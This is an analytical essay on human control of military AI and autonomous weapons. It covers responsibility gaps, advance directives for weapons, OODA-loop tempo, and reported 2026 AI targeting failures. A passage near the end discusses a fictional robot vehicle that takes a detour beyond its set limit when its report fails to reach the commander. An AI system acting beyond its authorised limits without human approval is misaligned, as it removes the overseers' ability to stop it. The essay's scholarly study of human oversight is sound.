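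In 2007, Robert Sparrow argued that using autonomous weapons would be unethical because a just war requires someone whom others can fairly hold responsible for the deaths in it. He considered the programmer, the commander and the machine, and found that none of them met this requirement. The programmer may have warned that the weapon could choose badly, the commander didn't choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

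An officer's signature shows who approved a strike, but not whether it is fair to blame her. Blame usually depends on whether she knew or should have known what she was doing, and whether she could have done otherwise. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Elke Schwarz sets a stricter test, drawn from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The decision must be the person's own, free of duress and undue influence, and she must know enough to foresee the likely results. An officer who has ten seconds, a score she can't inspect and a superior waiting for her answer hardly meets this test.

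### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls the operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame, which protects the system and the people who built it.

DiNapoli applies this to the US destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017, killing ten sailors. Navy investigators blamed the crew's complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedure, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode they were using, crew at other stations could take over the steering without the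 helmsman's agreement. Control moved to another station by accident, the crew became confused, and the ship turned into the tanker's path. According to reporting that DiNapoli cites, nobody who developed or deployed the system is known to have faced consequences.

The sailors made mistakes, and the design doesn't excuse all of them. But an inquiry that examined only the bridge crew's actions would have left the same screens on other ships.

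Amoroso and colleagues describe a temptation that seems to run the other way. If an officer overrides the software and is wrong, her superiors will blame her personally, but if she follows it, she can blame the software. Both accounts can be true, because this one concerns what she expects beforehand and the other concerns what an inquiry may do afterwards. She may approve a strike because she thinks she can blame the software, and then be blamed herself because hers is the only name on the form.

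### Blame for an approval in seconds

Whether such an officer deserves blame depends partly on what she could have done earlier. If she knew that the pace made checking impossible, and had a real chance to object or step aside, she bears some blame for agreeing to sign. Similarly, a driver who sets out exhausted bears some blame for a crash, even if he's asleep when it happens. If the officer had no such chance, or had good reason to think that others had tested the software properly, most of the blame belongs to the commander who set the pace and the officials who accepted the system.

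That makes the gap smaller than Sparrow feared, at least for decision-support systems. DiNapoli uses a hypothetical case to show how an inquiry might divide the blame. A commander sends a drone to kill a man aged 30 to 40 in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If many men in the area fitted the description, the fault lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the fault may lie with those who designed and tested it. If it could never tell yellow from blue and nobody had told the commander, the people who trained its operators may be at fault. DiNapoli adds that dividing the blame this way depends on good records.

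*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) also proposes collective responsibility as a possible way to deal with the gap. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and argues that AI, like artillery and strategic bombing before it, puts more distance between attackers and victims but leaves the moral structure of war fundamentally unchanged.

The comparison with artillery is helpful up to a point, since gunners are responsible for shelling a village even if they never see it. Unlike a shell, though, targeting software can propose what to strike. Shared responsibility also makes criminal liability hard to establish, because a court generally has to find intent or knowledge in a particular person, and ten people may each have made only a small, forgivable error. A state can pay compensation without such a finding, but then nobody has answered for the death. Giving the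 officer enough time doesn't remove the other people's responsibility, but it means that at least one person made a decision she can fairly answer for.

### Schwarz's doubt

An officer may need more than time to judge a strike well. Schwarz thinks it is wrong to picture her as a person using a tool, because she is one component of a system whose sensors, networks and software determine what she sees, in what form and how soon. People working with computers tend to rely on quick, automatic reasoning rather than slow deliberation, and frequent software updates may change the system before she has learned its faults.

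She also may not know what the software is responding to. Schwarz describes a network that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. Wolves tended to appear on snow and dogs on grass, so the network learned to sort the photographs by their backgrounds. She lacks the knowledge of the network that an officer may have of a human commander, whose training, preferences and prejudices help the officer judge whether to challenge a doubtful order.

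Speed adds to the problem. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that if a machine works faster than people can follow, they may not know when to switch it off until it is too late. Schwarz is "doubtful" that people can keep enough control to make a morally meaningful decision. She still thinks meaningful human control is useful as a legal concept, because it could secure a minimum of human involvement. But she fears that officers who rarely make hard moral decisions will lose the ability to make them.

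If she is right, an officer who can't examine the basis for a score may learn little more from it in ten minutes than in ten seconds. Supporters of human judgment would then have to restrict the kind of software used as well as its pace. An officer can check a tool that marks a truck in a video by looking at the video, but has much less to check when a tool gives a man a risk score from his phone records. In the strongest version of their case, supporters would keep such scoring tools out of decisions to kill unless the officer can see and test the evidence behind the score.

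### DiNapoli's standard for the Pentagon

DiNapoli wants the US Defense Department to stop talking about "the loop", because people can define it around whatever decision they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for deciding where to go but on the loop for deciding how fast. He adds that even someone asleep at the switch would count as in the loop.

He would ask instead whether a person keeps "the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. His standard would cover software that nominates targets, which the department's directive on autonomous weapons covers only when it is part of a weapon. People could exercise control by designing and testing a system, operating it, or overseeing it, and less control at one stage would require more at another. He compares this to a father near a road who lets his own well-taught child walk ahead but takes a neighbour's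 child by the hand.

DiNapoli answers the objection that people can't control what they can't independently check by pointing out that a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument. But a conductor can hear a wrong note, whereas a wrong recommendation can look the same as a right one. His example of oversight has the same problem, because a person supervising a swarm of drones can correct it after reports of mistaken strikes, which is too late to protect the first people it hit.

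He therefore only partly agrees with those who want human judgment on every strike. He objects to an officer pressing a button by reflex. But he doesn't require the power to intervene, although three of the four earlier definitions he compares include it. He also accepts that good design and testing can provide meaningful control even when nobody takes part in a particular engagement.

### The objection that people do worse

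People with plenty of time have massacred civilians, and tired or frightened soldiers have shot at threats that weren't there. Software doesn't get hungry, bored or angry. DiNapoli himself can easily imagine a system that assesses key aspects of distinction and proportionality faster and more accurately than people do.

If the objection is about haste, it supports giving officers more time. It is harder to answer if it applies to human judgment in general. Amoroso and colleagues can reply that an officer may catch some of the software's errors even if the software is more accurate on average. But that justifies a human check only while the officer prevents more harm than she causes by rejecting good advice. If the software improves enough, the check could lead to more deaths overall.

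Suppose software alone would cause 10 wrongful deaths in a campaign, and software with a human reviewer would cause 12. Someone who considers only the number of deaths would remove the reviewer, but someone who thinks no one should be killed unless a person can be held responsible would keep the reviewer despite the two extra deaths. More accurate testing can't settle that disagreement, though it could show whether armies actually face the choice.

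### The objection from weapons that act after launch

Armies have long used partly automated weapons. DiNapoli cites a count of at least 30 nations with autonomous or semi-autonomous defensive systems. The US Army's C-RAM detects incoming rockets and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. An operator certifies the target but has so little time to do it that some writers consider her out of the loop.

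*Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, argues that attackers may sometimes meet their legal duties by relying on autonomous weapons. On this view, a person can make a broad decision and leave software to apply it to individual targets. In *Out of the loop*, the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue that supporters of a ban on such weapons underestimate how far existing law will control them.

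Supporters of human judgment can accept that C-RAM fires without a human decision on each shot, because it shoots at shells, which carry no people, and waiting would endanger the people below. They would still require human judgment for every strike that may kill someone, including one by a defensive system that could mistake an aircraft for a rocket. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* is more permissive. It would prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop but accept some with a human on the loop under restrictive conditions.

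With other weapons, much depends on what the officer decides before launch. She has judged every target if she picks out a line of tanks and fires several missiles that divide the tanks among themselves, but not if she draws a box on a map and a missile searches it for anything that resembles a tank. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only search an area like this. British forces considered this incompatible with their rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

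A commander's judgment is also more likely to be out of date the longer a weapon searches for a target. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours looking for radar, and in that time the enemy can move a radar next to a school.

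## The case for deciding in advance

A commander who limits in advance what a weapon may attack, where and for how long can reduce the risk that his judgment will be out of date when it strikes. Supporters of advance decisions agree that killing people calls for slow deliberation, but they argue that this can take place before the loop starts. A commander can spend days deliberating with lawyers, engineers and intelligence staff, and then restrict the weapon to what he has decided. Supporters argue that an officer with ten seconds to approve a strike is badly placed to decide anything, and that armies should stop relying on her.

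Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, proposes that commanders sign an "advance control directive" before operations that are too fast for people to follow, or so slow that their attention would drift. The model is the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments she would accept if she could no longer decide for herself. Before signing, commanders would rehearse at a human pace, slowing down a simulated cyber defence or speeding up a long undersea patrol. They would then have time to argue about many of the hard cases before the machine encountered them.

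### How a commander binds a machine

An advance decision is a set of limits, each of which rules out some attacks. Schraagen (2024) argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that machines only ever have autonomy within bounds. When deciding in advance, the commander chooses many of those bounds.

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, starts with the class of target in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He explains that American autonomous weapons compare what they detect with a library of approved targets and attack nothing else. One of his examples is CAPTOR, a deep-water mine fielded in 1979 that ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. The risk of a mistake was very low because no civilians travel at that depth and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were.

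The risk of a mistaken attack also grows with the area a weapon searches and how long it searches. Suppose that in every 100 square kilometres, one tractor an hour crosses the weapon's path, and that the weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank one time in 100. If it searches 100 square kilometres for an hour, the chance of a mistaken attack is 1%. If it searches 400 square kilometres for five hours, it meets 20 tractors and the chance rises to about 18%. The American LOCAAS project developed a small missile that could search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. It passed its tests, but according to Work, Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared unintended attacks, especially over larger areas and longer searches.

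Commanders can also make up for a weapon's weaknesses by choosing where and when to use it. Nathan Wood (2026), writing in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, imagines a weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. A commander could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out.

The confidence threshold is the score above which the system may fire. It looks like a technical setting, but it contains a moral judgment. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, H the number of deaths if the system wrongly holds its fire, and M the number if it wrongly shoots. Shooting leads to fewer expected deaths when

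p × H > (1 − p) × M, which means p > M / (M + H)

If a missile would kill 90 sailors and a mistaken shot would kill 10 civilians, the threshold is 10%. If the mistaken shot would bring down an airliner with 210 people aboard, it is 70%. A commander can't lawfully decide just by adding up deaths, since he must also do everything feasible to verify the target. The formula also works only if the score is a true probability. Devitt warns that a score of 95% only describes how well an object fits the software's model, and that an enemy could build a fake truck with cardboard wheels that gets the same score.

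The commander also limits how much harm the system may do. He can load a smaller warhead or give the system a list of places and markings it must never strike. A cap on civilian deaths is harder to enforce, because it works only if the sensors can count civilians.

Finally, he sets conditions for stopping. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as Work describes it, a weapon that can't finish an attack in the time its commander intended must stop or get input from an operator.

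Work thinks constant supervision would often be impractical. One American bomb used in Iraq in 2003 released 40 submunitions, each of which found its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them all would have taken 40 operators. He fears a rule requiring live supervision would push commanders towards unguided weapons, which kill more bystanders.

### Ship air defence

Navies have been deciding in advance for decades. Kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 first pushed the American military to automate air defence, and the threat of atomic air attack then sped up the work. Aegis, the system that links the radars, computers and weapons of American cruisers and destroyers, first went to sea in 1983 aboard the USS *Ticonderoga*, according to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command.

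Crews prepare a ship's combat system by entering rules that the Navy calls "doctrine". *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the system's manuals, describes how these rules adjust and select the combat system's automatic reactions to threats. The specification distinguishes manual, semiautomatic and automatic ways of matching a weapon to each threat.

In Aegis's supervised automatic mode, the crew is on the loop. Work explains that such modes exist for raids with too many missiles for people to handle one at a time. The crew can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

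Deciding in advance suits ships unusually well. Almost nothing civilian looks like a missile flying just above the waves at 1,000 kilometres an hour, and the missile carries nobody. The value of the ship hardly changes from minute to minute. The captain who approves the rules is also aboard, so he suffers if they are too cautious. Even so, an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, with its crew making the decisions. Crews also need working screens to supervise the system, and the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reports continuing concerns about the reliability and software stability of Aegis's displays and radar.

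A captain who decides in advance relies heavily on earlier tests because he won't be there to correct each shot. When the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023, it kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but weakened the wording on testing. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, pointed out that tests and training now had to "provide sufficient confidence" in a weapon's behaviour, where the old text said "ensure".

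### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) connect Devitt's term to mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates choose how to carry it out. They propose that the person write the mission order instead of supervising its execution. They argue that constant supervision wastes the speed of an autonomous system and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. The commander would still hold the authority and answer for the result.

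In a fictional example that involves no strike, a robot vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital under threat of attack. The commander compares three routes, picks one that is partly under trees, and orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey, the vehicle must notify him with a recommendation. When it raises more dust than expected, it slows down on its own, because this adds only 2 to 3%.

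Devitt expects orders to machines to spell out many more options and decision paths than orders to people do, whereas Hepworth and colleagues rely more on the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose, method and desired result. An intent can cover cases that nobody listed in advance, but it has to be interpreted, and in their scheme the machine does part of the interpreting. Some of the judgments that the commander was supposed to make beforehand are therefore made by the machine during the loop, without a person.

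Hepworth and colleagues are optimistic that the machine can do this. The defence analyst Robert Bunker had earlier answered "yes and no" on whether four principles of mission command, including intent and initiative, could apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to yes. They cite recent advances in AI and their own story, but the robot in the story behaves well because they wrote it that way.

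### Extending a will or offloading it

Wood defends weapons that nobody can recall after launch. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for a weapon, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them. Wood thinks a person needs to be only in the policy loop. If a soldier wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed, and understands the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, the weapon extends his will. Wood compares this to setting a thermostat, which keeps a room at the chosen temperature while its owner does something else.

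A "will-offloading" system has the opposite effect. Wood's main example is decision-support software, including systems in which a person approves every strike. The officer sees the recommendation before she forms a view, and her later thinking starts from it. If she comes to trust the software more than herself, she is no longer really deciding. Wood allows that design and training can prevent this. Still, his argument is a serious challenge to anyone who measures human control by counting approvals, because a commander who launches an autonomous weapon after careful thought may have more control than an officer who approves 60 recommendations an hour.

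The contrast depends on how people behave as well as on the type of system. A tired captain can accept last month's settings for a defended zone as thoughtlessly as an officer accepts a score. Devitt again draws a useful test from medicine. A patient's directive carries less weight if she signed it on poor information, and similarly a commander who saw only part of the relevant facts can't fully answer for his decision.

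Wood's sense of control is also narrower than it may sound. If a soldier launches a weapon knowing that it confuses tanks with bulldozers, Wood would say that the soldier controls it even when it hits a bulldozer. That makes it clear who must answer for the strike, but Wood accepts that the strike may still have been wrong. He assumes that users are acting in good faith, rules out weapons that go on learning in the field, and says he isn't making a positive case for autonomous weapons.

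### From prediction to action

Sam White (2026), writing for the US Army War College in a personal capacity, thinks armies are already moving from the OODA loop to what he calls "predict-act", or P-A. Software first merges observing and orienting into instant recognition, then begins to anticipate what the enemy may do. In the last stage, it predicts one outcome with a confidence score, and a score above a preset threshold triggers action. People then set the conditions under which the machine acts instead of deciding whether to act.

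White counts Aegis, the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as early examples, because they predict where a missile will be and fire at that point. But he also uses "predict" for forecasting an enemy's next move and acting before the enemy makes it. These tasks are very different, because the laws of motion limit where a missile can be in three seconds, while an enemy commander can change his mind or may never have had the plan the software attributes to him. A missile tracker's good record is therefore little evidence of how well software can predict intentions.

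White acknowledges much of this danger. He writes that such a system may predict an event without identifying its cause, that an enemy could feed it false data, and that its training data contains no examples of unprecedented events. Two such systems could also trigger each other. On 6 May 2010, competing trading programs wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, and White fears a similar chain reaction between the military systems of nuclear powers.

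White wants commanders to require near-certainty in a tense standoff and accept less certainty in fast defensive fighting. This is consistent with the earlier formula. In a standoff, a mistaken shot could start a war, so M is enormous and M / (M + H) is close to 1. He would also make restraint the default response to uncertainty, have teams try to fool the army's software, and require staff to reconstruct the reasoning behind its plans by hand.

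### An order for a defended zone

An invented case shows how an advance decision can fail even if the software works perfectly. A destroyer is guarding a supply ship anchored off a friendly coast, and its captain expects missiles and slow attack drones overnight. He gives the air-defence system this order:

| Limit | The captain's choice |
|---|---|
| Target class | Missiles and drones, including any aircraft that sends no identification signal, doesn't answer the radio and descends towards the ships |
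| Area | Within 20 kilometres, on the seaward side |
| Duration | 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. |
| Confidence | At least a 95% match with the target class |
| Permitted harm | No shot if debris could fall on the town or a known fishing boat |
| Stopping | Automatic fire ends if the radar fails, a friendly aircraft enters or the watch officer stops it |

The captain has thought about airliners, which fly high and identify themselves. He has also thought about the fishing fleet and his own helicopter, which is due back at one. He and his legal adviser have tested the order in 200 simulated raids without a mistake.

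At 11:40 p.m., a small passenger plane with nine people aboard loses all electrical power over the sea, which disables its radio and identification signal. The pilot sees the lights of two ships and descends towards them, hoping to land on the water near someone who can help. The system reports a 97% match and prepares to fire.

The score is correct, because the plane fits the target class as the captain defined it. Better recognition software wouldn't help, since the mistake is in the definition. An officer who investigated might notice the unsteady flight, or call air traffic control and learn that a plane was missing. She would have some time to do this, since the plane takes four minutes to cover the 20 kilometres at 300 kilometres an hour, while a missile at 300 metres a second takes about 67 seconds.

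The captain could have let the system fire by itself only at objects faster than 600 kilometres an hour, which would arrive in less than two minutes, and left decisions about anything slower to the officer. This correction is easy once someone has thought of the case. His order also doesn't cover rescue. Devitt raises a similar question about an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded ship and could help only by revealing its position. A directive has to cover what the machine should do when it isn't fighting, which planners preparing for a raid can easily forget.

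Devitt reports extensive evidence that medical care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and no conversation covers every combination of illness and treatment. But she argues that machines are easier to limit than patients, so planning may work for some of their functions. That seems right for shooting down missiles at sea, but it gives little support to a directive for use in a city.

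### Facts known only at the time

The main objection to advance decisions concerns proportionality. The expected civilian harm and the military advantage can both change after the commander decides. For example, a captain can't assess at ten o'clock who will be beside a target at midnight. Devitt notes that the law expects commanders to make this assessment themselves, in the circumstances, and that courts ask what a reasonable military commander would have done.

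Supporters can answer that he doesn't need to know, provided the limits are narrow enough, because he can reason from the worst case. Suppose every attack the order allows would bring at least a certain military advantage and do at most a certain civilian harm. If that greatest harm wouldn't be excessive even for that smallest advantage, every attack under the order is proportionate. Stopping a missile heading for a crewed ship on the open sea, for example, brings a large advantage, and the likely civilian harm is close to zero.

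This reasoning fails when the commander can't put a reliable limit on either the civilian harm or the military advantage. A tank may stand alone at noon and have a family sheltering beside it an hour later. The advantage of attacking the tank can also disappear, for example if the crew has abandoned it, and then almost any civilian harm is excessive.

Narrow limits may also exclude the target. The US Navy's old Tomahawk anti-ship missile had to search everywhere its target could have gone since launch. In half an hour, a ship moving at 50 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 25 kilometres, so the missile would have to search almost 2,000 square kilometres. After an hour the area is four times as large. A small search area will often exclude the ship, but a commander who allows a large one can no longer be sure what else is in it.

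Orders that expire quickly leave less time for the facts to change. But if the captain's order lasted ten minutes, an officer would have to renew it 24 times in a four-hour watch. If he reviewed the whole situation each time, he would do much of the work the advance decision was meant to save. If he didn't, he would be renewing the order out of habit. Ten minutes would also have been too long to protect the passengers, because their plane needed only four minutes to reach the ships.

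The remaining safeguard is to make the system return unusual cases to a person. It can do this only if someone has defined what counts as unusual, and the plane looked like an ordinary target. The officer also needs time to decide, and a missile arrives too fast for that. Even with slower targets, the cases must be spread out. If 40 slow drones approached together, she would have four minutes for all of them, or six seconds each.

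Returning a case also requires a working link, and the commander must decide beforehand what happens without one. A missile searching for tanks can usually break off safely if it loses contact. But a ship that stops defending itself during a raid may sink, so White's default of restraint would be dangerous for the ship.

The story by Hepworth and colleagues shows how easily a robot can exceed its limit. Farther along the trail, a fallen tree blocks the robot's path, and the detour would add 7% to the journey. The robot reports this to the commander, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as good initiative, and with a wounded man aboard it may well be. But the robot exceeded its limit when nobody could stop it. A weapon that did the same could strike before the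 commander answered.

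## The case against treating speed as the goal

For Boyd, the advantage came from understanding the situation better than the opponent did and from making the opponent misunderstand it. Critics therefore think that both those who want to shorten the human decision and those who want to protect it miss the point of the OODA loop when they argue about minutes. If an army's picture of the situation is wrong, a faster cycle only brings the mistake sooner. Extra minutes for approval may not help either, because the approving officer relies on the same picture.

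The US military came close to such a mistake in the spring of 2026, during its war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship, and it misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard report, which officials treated as ordinary intelligence. One source told CNN that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and stopped the operation, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which relays the CNN story.

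At a Washington hearing that September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The ship's case supports that worry only in part. Officials needed time for a second look, but that time helped because they used it to examine how the report was produced. If they had spent the same minutes rereading its conclusion, they would probably have boarded the ship.

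### What Boyd meant by tempo

Both sides can quote Boyd's charts, many of which Richards (2017) reproduces in *The Essence of Strategy*. One, from a 1976 briefing on air combat, reads: "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives." In other charts, the purpose of quick changes is to confuse the enemy by making one's own side ambiguous. Slightly East of New (2015) adds that a much slower tempo is sometimes better.

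Boyd's account of the Mongol invasion of Khwarazm, in Central Asia, in 1219–20 combines speed with deception. The outnumbered Mongols advanced in widely separated columns and used propaganda and terror to unsettle the defenders. Richards redraws the campaign map as the Khwarazmian ruler would have seen it, with rumours from several directions and no clear sign of the main army. The Mongols were also more mobile than their enemies. But Boyd explained the success of guerrillas in much the same way, and his list of successful guerrilla campaigns includes China from 1927 to 1949, a war that took 22 years even if its raids were quick.

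TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) quotes scholarship on Boyd that puts relative tempo and variety of rhythm above absolute speed. In his foreword to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* by Brown and Osinga (2025), Hammond complains that people widely misrepresent the loop as a way to win by speeding up. He adds that Boyd didn't recommend speeding up as the only way to succeed, which concedes that Boyd considered it one way. The popular reading matters in practice because, according to *Colonel John Boyds Thoughts on Disruption*, the loop underpins American plans to connect all the armed services in one command network.

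The critics are right about why Boyd wanted speed, but they go too far if they suggest that he cared little about it. His charts are also not enough to settle how armies should use AI. Richards recalls that Boyd told anyone who treated his work as dogma to burn it.

### Timing, correction and scale

In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, written for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Daniels (2021) argues that a commander should act when his advantage over the enemy is greatest, which may not be the earliest possible moment. This argument doesn't depend on what Boyd meant.

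Suppose a ship has 16 interceptors and the enemy launches 12 decoys followed by 8 missiles. If the ship fires one interceptor at each object as soon as it appears, it uses 12 on decoys and has 4 left for the 8 missiles. If it can wait 20 seconds, until its radar can distinguish decoys from missiles, it has 2 interceptors for each missile. A computer could time this better than a tired crew, so the benefit of waiting doesn't necessarily justify requiring human approval.

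Daniels also warns that commanders who talk of outpacing an enemy's loop may assume that the enemy thinks the way they do. An enemy who wants to provoke a hasty attack benefits when commanders rush.

An army that speeds up its strikes without assessing their results faster can also repeat a mistake more times before discovering it. In the worked example, software cut the cycle from 200 minutes to 22. Suppose staff need a day to learn that a strike hit the wrong building. In the old cycle they would complete about 7 more strikes before they found out, and in the new one about 65. If the mistake came from an outdated list of buildings, many of those strikes could repeat it.

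Daniels doubts that the model works beyond its original setting, combat between two fighter pilots. Each pilot runs a single loop and sees the result within seconds. A campaign contains many loops, from a gun crew's to a president's, which run at different speeds and depend on one another, so false information can enter and spread in more places. Boyd saw part of this problem. In a passage Johnson quotes, he wrote that the faster rhythm of the lower levels must fit within the slower rhythm of the higher ones, or the whole loses cohesion. For example, a battery that can strike every minute may do harm if its government needs a week to decide whether it wants a ceasefire.

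History gives the scaling objection some support. During the Vietnam War, American computers processed data from sensors in the jungles of Laos to find North Vietnamese supplies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges the project mildly successful at best and notes that the enemy easily fooled it. It adds that by the end of the Cold War there was no conclusive evidence that systematic targeting had produced concrete effects. However, NATO never fought the Soviet army it had planned to target, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that the approach failed.

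The US Air Force has an initiative called "Dragon" that aims to hit 1,000 targets an hour, according to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. If people made the strike decisions one after another, they would have an average of 3.6 seconds for each. Even if the Air Force reached that goal, a commander couldn't tell from the number of targets hit whether the enemy was closer to giving up.

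### Where speed does decide

In some fights the faster side wins even with a poorer picture. Suppose the faster side moves first and is right with probability q. If it is wrong, its move simply fails, and the slower side then moves and is right with probability r. The faster side wins more often when

q > (1 − q) × r, which means q > r / (1 + r)

If the slower side is right 90% of the time, the faster side needs to be right only more than about 47% of the time to have the advantage. This helps explain why fighter pilots value speed so highly.

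This result assumes that a wrong first move does no harm. That is nearly true of missile defence over an empty sea, where a wasted interceptor harms nobody and a late one may mean losing the ship. It is often true of repairs to computer networks as well, where projections in The Cipher Brief show the average time before attackers use a newly disclosed flaw falling to an hour later in 2026 and to a minute by 2028. The assumption fails when an officer orders a strike on a truck in a village, because a mistaken strike kills the driver.

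Missile defence also shows that speed isn't enough. In 2003, as Johnson recounts, the automated system of an American Patriot battery misidentified a friendly aircraft. Its operators failed to correct the error, and an American F-18 pilot died. A faster system would not have prevented his death. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* reports that AI has shortened the time between detecting a target and firing at it, but notes that India fielded its Akashteer air-defence system in 2024 before fully settling the procedures for using it.

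The critics' view therefore needs an exception. Speed is a sensible goal where targets are easy to recognise, delay is deadly and a wrong shot does little harm. Johnson similarly considers automation useful where information is good and the necessary judgments are precise and fairly predictable.

### Johnson's case against automating the loop

Johnson thinks most command decisions don't meet those conditions. Machine learning works by induction, finding patterns in past cases and extending them to new ones. In war the enemy reacts, breaks the rules and invents new ones, so past cases can be a poor guide. People can also reason by abduction, looking for the explanation that best fits a surprising set of facts. If farmers' trucks all start carrying pipe in a month when nobody irrigates, an officer may suspect that someone is hiding rockets among the pipes. Software trained only to tell pipes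 from rockets might correctly report pipes.

Johnson also argues that armies cannot safely automate small tactical choices while people keep control of strategy. Suppose software at a border post returns fire within a second, as its rules allow, and the neighbouring country's software does the same. By the time ministers hear about it, soldiers may have died on both sides, giving each country a reason to retaliate. Johnson draws here on Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex organisations and found the greatest danger where a system's parts interact in unexpected ways and react too quickly for anyone to step in.

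AI may also disturb the chain of command. Junior officers under pressure to act faster might change a system's settings or launch countermeasures that contradict their government's aims. Generals with live information from the front might be tempted to take over those officers' decisions. If jamming then cut the officers off from their generals, they would have little practice in making decisions themselves.

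Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by RAND, an American research organisation, in which decisions at machine speed led to quicker escalation and the machines had difficulty responding to signals of de-escalation. This fits Johnson's fear, but a wargame's result depends heavily on the rules its designers choose.

### Johnson's claims and the systems of 2026

Johnson limited his argument to "narrow" AI, such as facial recognition and navigation software, and conceded that a future general AI could complete the whole loop without people. Military software in 2026 no longer fits that category well. Dan Summers describes in War on the Rocks how the United States, in the war with Iran, used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which runs Anthropic's language model Claude, to help generate and prioritise targets. Language models can propose several explanations for unfamiliar facts and revise them when a user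 objects. The best tool in DASH 3 also planned better than people on problems outside their normal training. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) begins with AI's work on courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base.

Johnson's claim that machines can't cope with novel situations therefore looks too strong. But good performance in an exercise doesn't show that they can cope with an enemy trying to mislead them. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that a system rewarded for following existing doctrine may do badly against irregular tactics, which developers can hardly anticipate in its training data. It adds that such systems may recommend escalation because they give too little weight to political consequences. These warnings are reasons for more testing, but they don't show how often current systems fail.

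The case of the Chinese ship is also inconclusive. CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, and people misread cargo lists too. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating (2026) that there were always bad intelligence officers. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

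A worse failure came on the first day of the war with Iran, when an American strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating attributes it to the probable use of outdated data in Maven, although questions about the system's role remain open. A more capable model with the same outdated record might have made the same mistake, unless it compared the record with newer evidence. Palantir has since upgraded Maven to recheck its intelligence before making recommendations. Critics of speed should welcome this change, although a machine now does the checking that Johnson would assign to a person.

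Some of Johnson's argument doesn't depend on how capable the machines are. He asks which national interests are worth soldiers' lives, and when restraint should outweigh coercion. A model might predict the consequences of each choice better than any general, but someone would still have to decide how much each consequence matters, and voters can't remove a model from office. His warning about tactical choices may become more urgent as software improves, because armies will trust the software with more of those choices.

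### Oversight as a strategic advantage

Summers is also concerned about choices that no rule can settle. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces *could* strike a target lawfully, and a policy adviser considers whether they *should*. Summers imagines a senior enemy commander, responsible for scores of deaths, in a compound in a crowded district. Intelligence staff have identified him, and the expected civilian harm is within legal limits. But the compound is near a treasured cultural site, and the commander is in talks with a faction secretly exploring a ceasefire. He is about to leave, and nobody knows where he will go. Better software can get the strike there in time, but Summers thinks a person must weigh losing the target against losing the talks.

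He argues that such restraint gives Western countries a strategic advantage because it helps hold alliances together and keeps public support at home for a war. Even a lawful strike can divide a coalition or alienate the local people who supply its intelligence. If a government removes oversight to match an authoritarian enemy's pace, it gives up an advantage the enemy lacks.

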